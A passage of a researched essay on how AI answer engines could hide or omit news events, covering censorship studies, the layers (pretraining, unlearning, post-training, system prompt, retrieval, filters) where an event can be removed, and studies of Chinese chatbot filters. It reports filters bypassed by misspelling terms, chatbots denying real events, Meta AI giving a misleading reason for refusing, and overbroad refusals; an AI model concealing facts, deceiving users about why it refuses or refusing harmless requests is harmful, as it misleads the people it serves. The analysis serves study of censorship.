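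The Instagram block seems to explain the jump in Twitter use better than the protests do. Twitter use on the mainland did not rise noticeably in the first two days of the protests, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where the protests mattered most and Instagram still worked. The newcomers weren't especially political either. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Within a day or so, though, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

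Hobbs and his co-author call this a "gateway effect" and distinguish it from the Streisand effect, in which a ban itself makes people curious. People who already used Instagram wanted it back and came across political material along the way. The researchers expect the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, what it removes has no good substitute and evasion carries little risk of punishment. That may be why the government slowed Google down for several years before blocking it in 2014.

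A silent omission in an AI answer probably wouldn't have this effect. Someone who asks about the port strike and reads only about wages and cranes hasn't lost anything they were used to having, so they aren't pushed to look elsewhere. If the government shut off the whole chatbot, or the company made it refuse most questions about politics, users would have a reason to find a replacement, which might mention the shooting.

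The Instagram block still achieved much of its immediate purpose, since nearly half of the users in the sample stopped posting. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because people who tag their locations may differ from those who don't, although the app rankings and Wikipedia figures don't depend on tags. Some of the political effect lasted. Among Twitter users discussing the dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017, about three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the block.

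A crisis can also overcome friction, because people want news badly enough to make an effort to get it. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found that this happened during the pandemic, in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*. Margaret Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel of friction" in APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. By the same reasoning, an AI company would find it harder to hide the shooting from people in the port city than from a foreigner with a passing interest.

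### The students who didn't use their free access

Removing a block doesn't necessarily lead people to read what was behind it. Chen and Yang (2018) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* with 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They set aside the 331 who already used tools to evade censorship and randomly divided the other 1,476 into groups. About two-thirds received a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month. During the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some students with the tool and some without it to read foreign news. The tool recorded which foreign sites its users visited, with their agreement.

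Only 55% of the students who received access without encouragement activated it. They hadn't simply overlooked the message, because 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account through the same channels activated it within a week. Among those who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites. They spent more time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

The encouragement began with four newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently from domestic ones, but these had little effect. The researchers then offered students $2.50 for each correct answer to quiz questions they could answer from the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Time spent on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated the tool. It remained higher after the payments ended,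 and about 23% of the encouraged students later paid to keep their access.

The reading changed what they knew and thought. Compared with students who hadn't received both access and encouragement, they knew more about recent events that Chinese media had not covered and reported about 21% less trust in the central government. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy, but not always more accurate, since their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market were too low.

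At the start, fewer than 1% of the students said they were unaware that China censored the internet, so ignorance of censorship can't explain why the other students read so little. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, though they can't rule out that the encouraged students kept reading out of habit. Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too." The Americans who read one side of the school-merger debate made a similar mistake when they rated their information as adequate.

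News also spread slowly from one student to another. If a student who actively read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that at this rate such news would not reach the whole student body, even if many more students received free access. If all of them also received the encouragement, the same model predicts that everyone would become informed. Censorship that relies on people's lack of interest can therefore fail quickly once they become interested.

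The researchers paid elite students to look at one particular newspaper, so the results may not apply to older or less educated people, or to readers who already use several news sources. But they cast doubt on the assumption that people would find an omitted fact as soon as it was easily available. The local newspaper's report on the port shooting could be one click away from the AI answer and still have few readers.

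### Would a notice help?

When Google opened a censored search engine in China in 2006, it compromised between refusing to show results and removing them silently. It left out pages that the authorities objected to, but told users in a line on the results page when it had done so. Someone searching for the port strike would have learned that results were missing, but not what they contained.

Roberts's experiment with blocked articles suggests that such a notice could make people look further. The Beijing students give some reason to doubt this, since nearly all of them knew about censorship in general and most still didn't read foreign news. Learning about a specific block seems to have had a different effect. In April 2016, some of the students realised that China had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders, and they then spent significantly more time reading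 it. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Chen and Yang did not randomly choose which students learned about the block.

The results suggest that the wording of a notice matters. Most readers would learn little from a permanent warning under every AI answer that it may be incomplete. A notice that the operator had excluded reports of deaths at the port would give them a better reason to look elsewhere. Nobody in these studies used a chatbot, so this is a guess about how readers of AI answers would behave.

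A notice like Google's also helps researchers, who can enter thousands of search terms and record which ones trigger it to learn roughly what the censor wants to hide. They cannot use this method when a company removes results silently.

### How far the comparison with AI answers goes

Historians can study only the hidden censorship that somebody discovered, so history is a biased guide to it. The cases above show what some censors gained by hiding their work and what others lost by failing to hide it, but not how often concealment succeeds.

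The closest parallel is the ease of revision, and AI companies have an advantage over the Soviet publishers. Changing a system prompt can affect the next answer for every user at once, without asking anyone to cut out and replace pages. Owners of the old encyclopedia could compare its pages with the replacements, but few people keep last month's chatbot answers to compare with this month's.

An answer engine also replaces many sources with one text more effectively than the emperor's library could. Its answer reaches the reader directly, while reading the sources takes extra clicks, which add mild friction even if nobody intends it. The Chinese evidence suggests that such small inconveniences can keep most people away from material they are free to read.

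The comparison is weakest on control. The Chinese government could block Instagram for the whole mainland, and the Qianlong Emperor could send officials to search houses across his empire, but no single state controls all the major AI models. China has its own rules for AI services, but they don't bind a model run in Brazil. If the interior ministry persuaded one American company to leave out the shooting, a rival's model might still report it. This protection is weaker in a country that blocks foreign models, where an AI omission would add to the older kinds of friction.

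Leaving a report out of an answer also doesn't destroy the report. The newspaper's page stays online unless somebody takes it down, and archives may hold copies. Surviving copies mattered in the earlier cases too, since people today can read what the encyclopedia once said about Beria because uncut volumes survive. But a surviving copy helps only people who look for it, and most of the Beijing students didn't look.

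Finally, anyone can question a model repeatedly. A printed encyclopedia gives every reader the same entry, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its filter has to work for every phrasing. Suppose a filter hides the deaths at the port in 98% of answers. If 100 people ask and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one person learns of the deaths is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

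That person may not notice anything unusual, because an answer that mentions the deaths looks ordinary. Somebody could discover the omission only by comparing that answer with the other 99.

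## Where in a model or its software can an event be removed?

A company that wanted to keep the deaths at the port out of its answers could do so at six points, from the choice of training text to the final check on a reply.

| Removal point | Who controls it | When a change reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model's developer | When the developer trains and releases a new model |
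| Removal of knowledge from a trained model | The developer, or anyone with an open-weight copy | When the altered model replaces the old one |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone with an open-weight copy | When the altered model replaces the old one |
| System prompt | The operator of the service | Almost at once |
| Retrieval | The operator and whoever runs the search index | Almost at once |
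| Filters on questions and answers | The operator | Almost at once |

An open-weight model is one that other people can download, run and alter. The developer and the operator are often the same company, as with ChatGPT. A business that rents access to someone else's model usually controls only the system prompt, retrieval and filters.

### Selecting the pretraining text

The developer could delete every page about the shooting before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this kind of filtering on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their software first searched for terms on a blocklist and kept about 92% of documents without further checks. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version,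 the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

Models trained on the remaining text did poorly on the unwanted biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models kept doing poorly on it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by pushing a model away from unwanted medical text during pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

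Both experiments removed whole subjects, which is different from removing a single event. The shooting might appear on only a few dozen pages, but these could include a union newsletter, a court filing and a forum post. A blocklist broad enough to catch them all would also delete ordinary shipping news. Missing one or two pages might not matter, though, since a model may reproduce little about a thinly covered event anyway. Hiding a famous massacre would mean deleting far more, because it appears in histories, biographies, song lyrics and arguments about other massacres. Filtering therefore works best on obscure events, which are also the ones that the fewest readers could check from memory.

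A user would see no sign of the gap, because the model has no information about the event to reveal. But training takes weeks or months, according to Stuff, so a developer can't use this method to satisfy a ministry that complains about a model already in use. Retrieval can also undo the omission. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied with the question, as it would be if a search fetched the news agency's report.

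### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Researchers call attempts to take something out of a finished model "machine unlearning". According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most methods that rely on further training adjust the model's parameters to make a sum like this one as small as possible:

J = λ₁F + λ₂R + γΩ

F penalizes retaining the unwanted material, R penalizes errors on material the developer wants to keep, and Ω penalizes moving far from the original parameters. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and γ set how much each penalty counts. In the simplest version, F is the usual prediction error with its sign reversed, so the penalty falls as the model gets worse at predicting reports of the shooting. If the developer sets λ₁ too high, the model may also lose information about the rest of the strike.

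Ideally, the result would be statistically indistinguishable from a model that had never trained on those reports. Xu and colleagues point out that neither good results on a list of test questions nor a refusal to answer establishes this, because the model may still hold the fact. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

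Glarou and Jaggi note that further training can quickly reverse unlearning. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, so an imperfect removal might last longer there. The developer would also have to deal with copies outside the model, since search indexes, caches and saved conversations can bring the fact back.

A related technique, knowledge editing, replaces one association with another. A developer could use it to change the death toll from three to zero. The answer would then contain a false claim that readers could check, rather than an omission.

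### Post-training

In post-training, the developer could reward replies that describe the strike without the deaths. The model would still contain the fact, and some answers might include it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found this pattern in two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which often stated falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly. They collected ten answers to each of 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compared them with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model.

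The models gave more of the facts when the researchers had them continue a document instead of answering a chat message, or first showed them truthful answers on other subjects. No method removed every falsehood. The models were nearly as good as an uncensored model at judging which of their own answers were false. Because the researchers picked questions that the models tended to get wrong, the results don't measure how common such answers are in everyday use.

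*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers evidence about when this behaviour enters a model. Researchers took a version of Qwen2.5 from before post-training and trained it to imitate the finished version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The imitation carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive Chinese ones. The same procedure produced no such failure with Meta's Llama 2. This fits the idea that post-training introduced the sensitivity, although it can't show that anyone intended it.

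A model's displayed reasoning can also show that something was left out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers to 646 sensitive prompts and found that material in the reasoning was often missing from the answer. DeepSeek's published description doesn't make clear whether a separate filter acts between the reasoning and the answer, so post-training may not be the only cause.

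Changes made this late can also be undone by accident. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a "decensored" version of R1 that was supposed to discuss subjects the original avoided. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared this model with a compressed copy, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen Square, and the uncompressed model refused none of them.

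### The system prompt

The operator could add a sentence to the system prompt, for example telling the model to mention only casualties that the ministry has confirmed. This can target a single fact, costs almost nothing and is as easy to withdraw as to add. It is also fragile, because the model's parameters or the pages it has just fetched may still contain information about the unconfirmed deaths, and users sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions.

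An instruction may not override earlier training either. Casademunt and colleagues told the Qwen models to be completely honest and withhold nothing, but other methods worked more reliably.

A convincing omission would have to cover the consequences of the event as well. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes a test of prompts that tell a model to answer as if it knew of nothing that happened after a certain year. Some questions are about what would have happened without a later surprise, such as a cancellation, and the model passes only if the surprise doesn't influence its answer. A model told to hide the shooting faces a similar problem. It might leave the deaths out of an answer about the strike, then mention the inquiry into them when somebody asks why the police chief resigned.

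Operators can also use the system prompt to add facts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that system prompts may contain information from after a model's training cutoff. It also finds stated cutoffs unreliable, since training text may run a few months past the published date. A user therefore can't be sure that the cutoff explains why an event is missing.

### Deciding whether to search, and what to fetch

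If the shooting happened last week, the answer depends on whether the software searches the web and which pages it fetches, and hardly at all on the training text.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, *Wired* magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity's answer suggested that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

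*Wired* called the errors "expected behavior" because the training text for that version of ChatGPT stopped in September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review disputed this in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first failure probably came from the software that decides whether a question needs a search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, and AI companies don't disclose how they make this choice.

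OpenAI says in its marketing that ChatGPT chooses whether to search based on the question. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it, so the answer may have relied on old data.

Nobody seems to have intended these denials, but they may do more harm than a silent omission, because they could convince a reader who had heard the news correctly that it was a hoax. They were easy to catch because Maduro's capture was front-page news, but a denial of the port shooting might go unnoticed for much longer.

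When a model doesn't search, its post-training affects whether the user learns that there is a gap in its knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used questions about dated events to estimate where models' knowledge ended. When asked about later events, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, while its much smaller Gemma 3 model declined 13%.

Live search can lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know." The Decoder reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had audited how ten leading chatbots handled false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (The Star, 2025) reported that people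 who asked chatbots for reliable updates after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025 received contradictory and inaccurate replies.

An operator that wanted to hide the shooting could exclude the local newspaper and the news agency from retrieval, or rank them far below the ministry's statement. The model would then write an accurate summary of the pages it received, with working links and no error message. If the operator rents its search index from another company, that company could do the same without the operator's knowledge.

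Services with different sources can produce very different answers. The China Media Project asked several Chinese chatbots about a driver who had deliberately hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang province. Most had no information about the attack. Kimi-K2 gave a detailed answer that drew on articles posted on the social media app WeChat, which are no longer online.

### Filters on the question and the answer

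Chinese rules require AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and avoid forbidden content. Developers can't realistically remove all of that content from the pretraining text, and post-training is too inconsistent to guarantee compliance, so the services add separate filters. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a February 2026 security conference paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, examines these filters in five chatbots.

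With the help of three specialists in Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions likely to cause trouble and translated them so that they had each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked each chatbot all 240 versions five times, with web search available. They then compared the text each service sent to the browser with the text that appeared on the screen. The table shows how many questions each chatbot blocked at least once.

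| Chatbot (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) |

These percentages come from questions designed to provoke censorship, so they would be far lower for ordinary use. They also don't measure how freely each chatbot answered, because an evasive answer that got past the filter wasn't counted as a block. All five companies have changed their services since then.

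An input filter stops a question before the software searches or writes anything. The filters on DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions in all five runs. These included questions about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the massacre. Qwen also blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in full in Chinese.

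Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions after a search but before writing an answer, when the links had already reached the user's computer. Kimi did this 121 times, on 30 questions, and Baidu-Chat did it 69 times, on 28 questions. In another 38 cases, Baidu-Chat stopped after choosing its search terms but before returning any results.

Output filters check the answer as the model writes it. All five chatbots had them, but they were inconsistent. Counting each service separately, 349 questions were blocked at this stage, but only 29 of those were blocked in every run. A sensitive phrase may appear in one answer and not the next. The filters could also block harmless facts. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the underlying model named Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

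Retrieval may make output blocks more likely by bringing sensitive material into the answer. Among questions that weren't stopped at the input stage, DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer 22% of the time after a search and 88% of the time without one. However, Baidu-Chat showed the opposite pattern, and DeepSeek may have searched more often on the most sensitive questions.

Some blocks were obvious. Qwen displayed a "content security warning", and Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes showed part of an answer before replacing it with a message that the topic was out of scope. Others looked like ordinary replies. DeepSeek's input filter produced no warning or pop-up, so a user couldn't tell its blocks from refusals by the model. Slides from the researchers' Censored Planet Lab include a typical message: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Doubao's refusals also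 looked like normal answers, although a pop-up suggested changing the subject.

When Baidu-Chat blocked an output, it sent the browser a complete answer, but the page displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. Users might easily mistake that for a fault.

Ablove and colleagues got past the input and output filters for every blocked question just by misspelling or rewording sensitive terms.

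The researchers also saw a few examples of something closer to silent omission. When they asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his job as foreign minister, one answer called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four said that he had been dismissed and cited reports of an extramarital affair. The researchers attribute the "normal rotation" answer to the model's training rather than a filter. Someone who received only that answer would have had no reason to suspect it, but anyone who asked several times would probably have noticed the contradiction.

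### Blocked names and the attempt on Trump's life

American companies have used fixed blocks too. Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users found that it couldn't write the name David Mayer. It broke off partway through, deleted what it had written and displayed an error, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect in its tests.

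OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still caused errors after the fix.

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the block affected only OpenAI's consumer apps. Programmers could still get the names from the same models through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the models. The models still contained the information, and a filter in the app was stopping the answers. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had settled with OpenAI after ChatGPT generated false, damaging claims about him.

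Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI handled another man's request to delete his data by blocking his name, which is much easier than removing him from a model. In a comment under the article, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards dated the filter to April 2023. If he is right, this very visible block ran for about a year and a half before it made headlines, presumably because few people ask about the names on the list.

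The filter was also imprecise. It affected everybody called David Mayer, and it probably wouldn't have stopped an answer that referred to Hood only as "the mayor".

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Later that month, people noticed that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, wouldn't discuss the shooting. Cercone and Swann (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, described a screenshot in which the chatbot said it couldn't help and didn't always have the latest information. The same user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, which had begun after the shooting, and received a detailed answer. In another screenshot, Meta AI called the assassination attempt "a fictional event".

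Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024) that early reports of the shooting were full of confusion and conspiracy theories, so Meta had programmed the chatbot not to answer questions about it. He admitted that the company should have lifted the restriction sooner. He attributed the "small number of cases" in which the chatbot denied the event to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things that aren't true. Kaplan denied any bias and didn't specify whether the restriction was in the system prompt, a filter or somewhere else.

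By his account, Meta was being cautious, and the experts PolitiFact interviewed also doubted that it was trying to favour a candidate. But when the chatbot refused to answer, it misled users by telling them it might not have current information, when Meta had decided that it shouldn't answer. Users found the problem by comparing its responses on two topics, which worked because both were famous. When PolitiFact's staff tried the same questions on 29 and 30 July, they received summaries of the shooting.

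Google had a similar problem in ordinary search. Its autocomplete feature, which suggests searches as people type, offered no suggestions about the assassination attempt. Google said in a thread on X that its protections against suggestions about political violence were out of date. Searches for Trump still returned results about him, so users could still find the information without the suggestions.

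### Which routes leave traces

Combining methods doesn't necessarily make an omission harder to notice. Suppose post-training keeps the deaths at the port out of 80% of answers, and an output filter blocks 90% of the answers that still mention them. Of every 100 people who ask what happened, 80 get a fluent answer without the deaths, 18 see an error and 2 learn about the deaths. The filter cuts the number who learn about the deaths from 20 to 2, but it gives the 18 who see an error a reason to suspect that the company is hiding something.

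The filter could avoid this by discarding the draft and having the model write another that leaves out the deaths. Ablove and colleagues could compare only what a service sent with what it displayed, so they wouldn't have seen a draft that never left the company's servers. The only clues might be longer waits or occasional slips.

An event after the training cutoff can be removed most completely at retrieval, by leaving the relevant pages out of the search index. The model has no other source for the event, so it can't report it even in one answer out of fifty, and rewording the question won't help. The user's best chance of finding out is to use a service with a different index.

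An older event is harder to remove. The developer would have to filter the pretraining text and the operator would have to control retrieval, because either source could provide information about the deaths. This might work for an obscure strike, but filtering would probably miss some passing references to a well-known massacre. Post-training and system prompts are more practical for well-known events, but they leave the fact in the model, so a persistent user may still be able to elicit it.

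Every way of deliberately removing an event also leaves a written record at the company, such as a blocklist, an instruction or a set of sample answers. The employees who wrote this material can see it, but users can't.

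## Do models leave out politically sensitive facts?

Most researchers outside AI companies who look for omissions ask many models the same questions and compare the replies. On political subjects, they have found many refusals and a good deal of slant, meaning answers whose wording or choice of points favours one side. They have less evidence of silent omission, because they can't count omissions without a standard for a complete answer.

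### Fourteen models describe the same politicians

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, researchers at Ghent University used agreement among models as their standard. They analysed replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about", followed by the name of one of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. Seven of the models came from US companies, three from China, two from Russia and one each from France and Israel. All the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe products that their makers have long since replaced.

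About 5,200 of the 156,486 replies (3.3%) were refusals. The researchers set aside another 8.8% because the model had described the wrong person. Several models refused most often when asked about people from their own part of the world. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about Russian-born figures, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others. A version of Google's Gemini with its usual safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page. Some of the refusals may be harmless, since a model that said it had never heard of the person could also count as refusing.

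To find omissions, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each usable description. It recorded whether the description credited or blamed the person in relation to the UN's development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and 14 international crimes such as genocide and corruption. A description counted as having an omission if it left out a point, such as a general's war crimes, that at least 80% of the models with usable descriptions mentioned. The researchers say they often can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

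The results for omissions were less clear than those for refusals. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit more than the others. GPT-4o omitted less but still left out a widely mentioned crime for 9% (about 28) of a group of 310 people from developed countries.

Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them. A test that counted only refusals would have made it look more open than DeepSeek or Qwen. However, the researchers didn't adjust for length, and Wenxiaoyan's descriptions were short, averaging 1,052 tokens against DeepSeek's 2,884. Claude's were even shorter, at 1,011 tokens, which may explain why it ranked among the worst for omissions even though its American developer has no obvious reason to protect these people.

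### A fact that every model omits doesn't count

The 80% rule limits what the researchers could find. When all 14 models give a usable description, at least 12 must mention a fact (80% of 14 is 11.2) before its absence from any other answer counts.

| Models that mention the fact | Models that omit it | Share that mention it | Omissions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 93% | 1 |
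| 12 | 2 | 86% | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 79% | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 14 | 0% | 0 |

The count rises to two and then falls to zero.

This matters for the Chinese results because three of the 14 models were Chinese. Suppose all three describe a Chinese leader without mentioning an accusation that the other 11 include. Agreement is only 79%, so the accusation doesn't qualify and none of the three omissions counts. But if DeepSeek refuses to discuss the leader, it is dropped from the calculation. Agreement then rises to 85% (11 of 13 models), and the omissions by Qwen and Wenxiaoyan both count.

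The rule can also make non-Western models look worse than they are. Most of the 14 models are Western, so a point that Western writers consider essential can pass the threshold even if writers elsewhere reasonably dispute it, as the Ghent researchers acknowledge. They also found at least one point of agreement for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, compared with 102 of the 408 people born in other Asian countries. With only nine people, a single omission changes a model's rate by about 11 percentage points.

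A lower threshold would catch more shared omissions, but it would also count ordinary differences in emphasis. For an obscure event such as the port strike, no threshold would help much. If the models all learned about the strike from the same few pages, and those pages left out the deaths, the models' answers would agree and all omit the deaths. Finding that omission requires a list of facts from an outside source.

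### What China requires of AI companies

China is the clearest place to look for deliberate omissions, because its government openly orders AI companies to restrict political content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) gives the most detailed account of them here.

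The Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the country's image. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator reported that 238 services did so in 2024. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

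The government leaves much of the work to the companies, then audits how their models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources. It also said that other companies, including 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. Government pressure therefore affects both the training text and the filters that companies add later.

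Harm to "the nation's image" is a vague offence, so companies have a reason to avoid more than the rules prohibit, as publishers did under the Qianlong Emperor.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics and judged the answers against facts they had chosen themselves, rather than facts chosen by models. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist who was arrested. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked.

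They asked nine models the questions, generally in 100 separate conversations each. The Chinese models were Baichuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, from 2023, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Seven of the nine are about three years old.

When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu left refusals out of the comparison.

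The two groups differed less in accuracy. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was only about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. The automated grading agreed with human reviewers 83% of the time, so small differences between models may reflect grading errors.

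Pan and Xu sorted these failures into three types:

- **Refutation** disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one.
- **Avoidance** leaves out the key information. An answer about internet censorship in China said that the government manages the internet according to law and creates a "clean space", but didn't mention the Great Firewall.
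- **Fabrication** replaces the truth with something false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Avoidance is the type closest to silent omission. The article gives no separate count for each type, so readers can't tell how much of DeepSeek's 22% was omission. Some of the fabrications may be ordinary hallucinations about people who rarely appear in the training text.

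Refusals sometimes extended to questions that weren't political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would have no reason to connect the refusal with politics.

Pan and Xu ran their main experiment through APIs, so their figures may not match what people see in the companies' apps. In their manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation by suggesting a change of topic, then deleted the conversation from the user's history.

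### Do the rules explain the difference?

Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons unrelated to the 2023 rules. Their developers may have less computing power or customers with different tastes. They may also train on more text from the Chinese web, where censors have already deleted a great deal.

To test the first two explanations, Pan and Xu looked at 30 of the 145 questions, chosen because they covered less sensitive subjects and Baidu's censored search engine had information on them. Chinese models' refusal rates were substantially lower on these questions, and the gap with American models was much smaller. If weak technology or different customers had caused the refusals, Chinese models should have done badly on these questions too.

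That result doesn't rule out the influence of censored training text. Censors delete sensitive material and leave most other subjects alone, so a model that learned from what remained would also struggle mainly with sensitive questions. To address this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. All the models they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, which suggests that the training text matters. But changing the language made much less difference than changing from an American model to a Chinese one.

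ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect. This may be a sign that the rules increased refusals, but Pan and Xu don't put much weight on it, because ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness and one model can't establish a trend.

They conclude that regulation is probably an important cause but that their comparison can't prove it, which seems right. The case for calling these omissions censorship in the narrow sense is still stronger than for most AI omissions, because the government has published the order to restrict content and the regulator has described companies carrying it out.

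### How state media reaches American models

Training text also influences models from companies outside China. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether governments affect American models by controlling what appears on the web. Their work suggests that the "flooding" that Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, described can also end up in a model's pretraining text.

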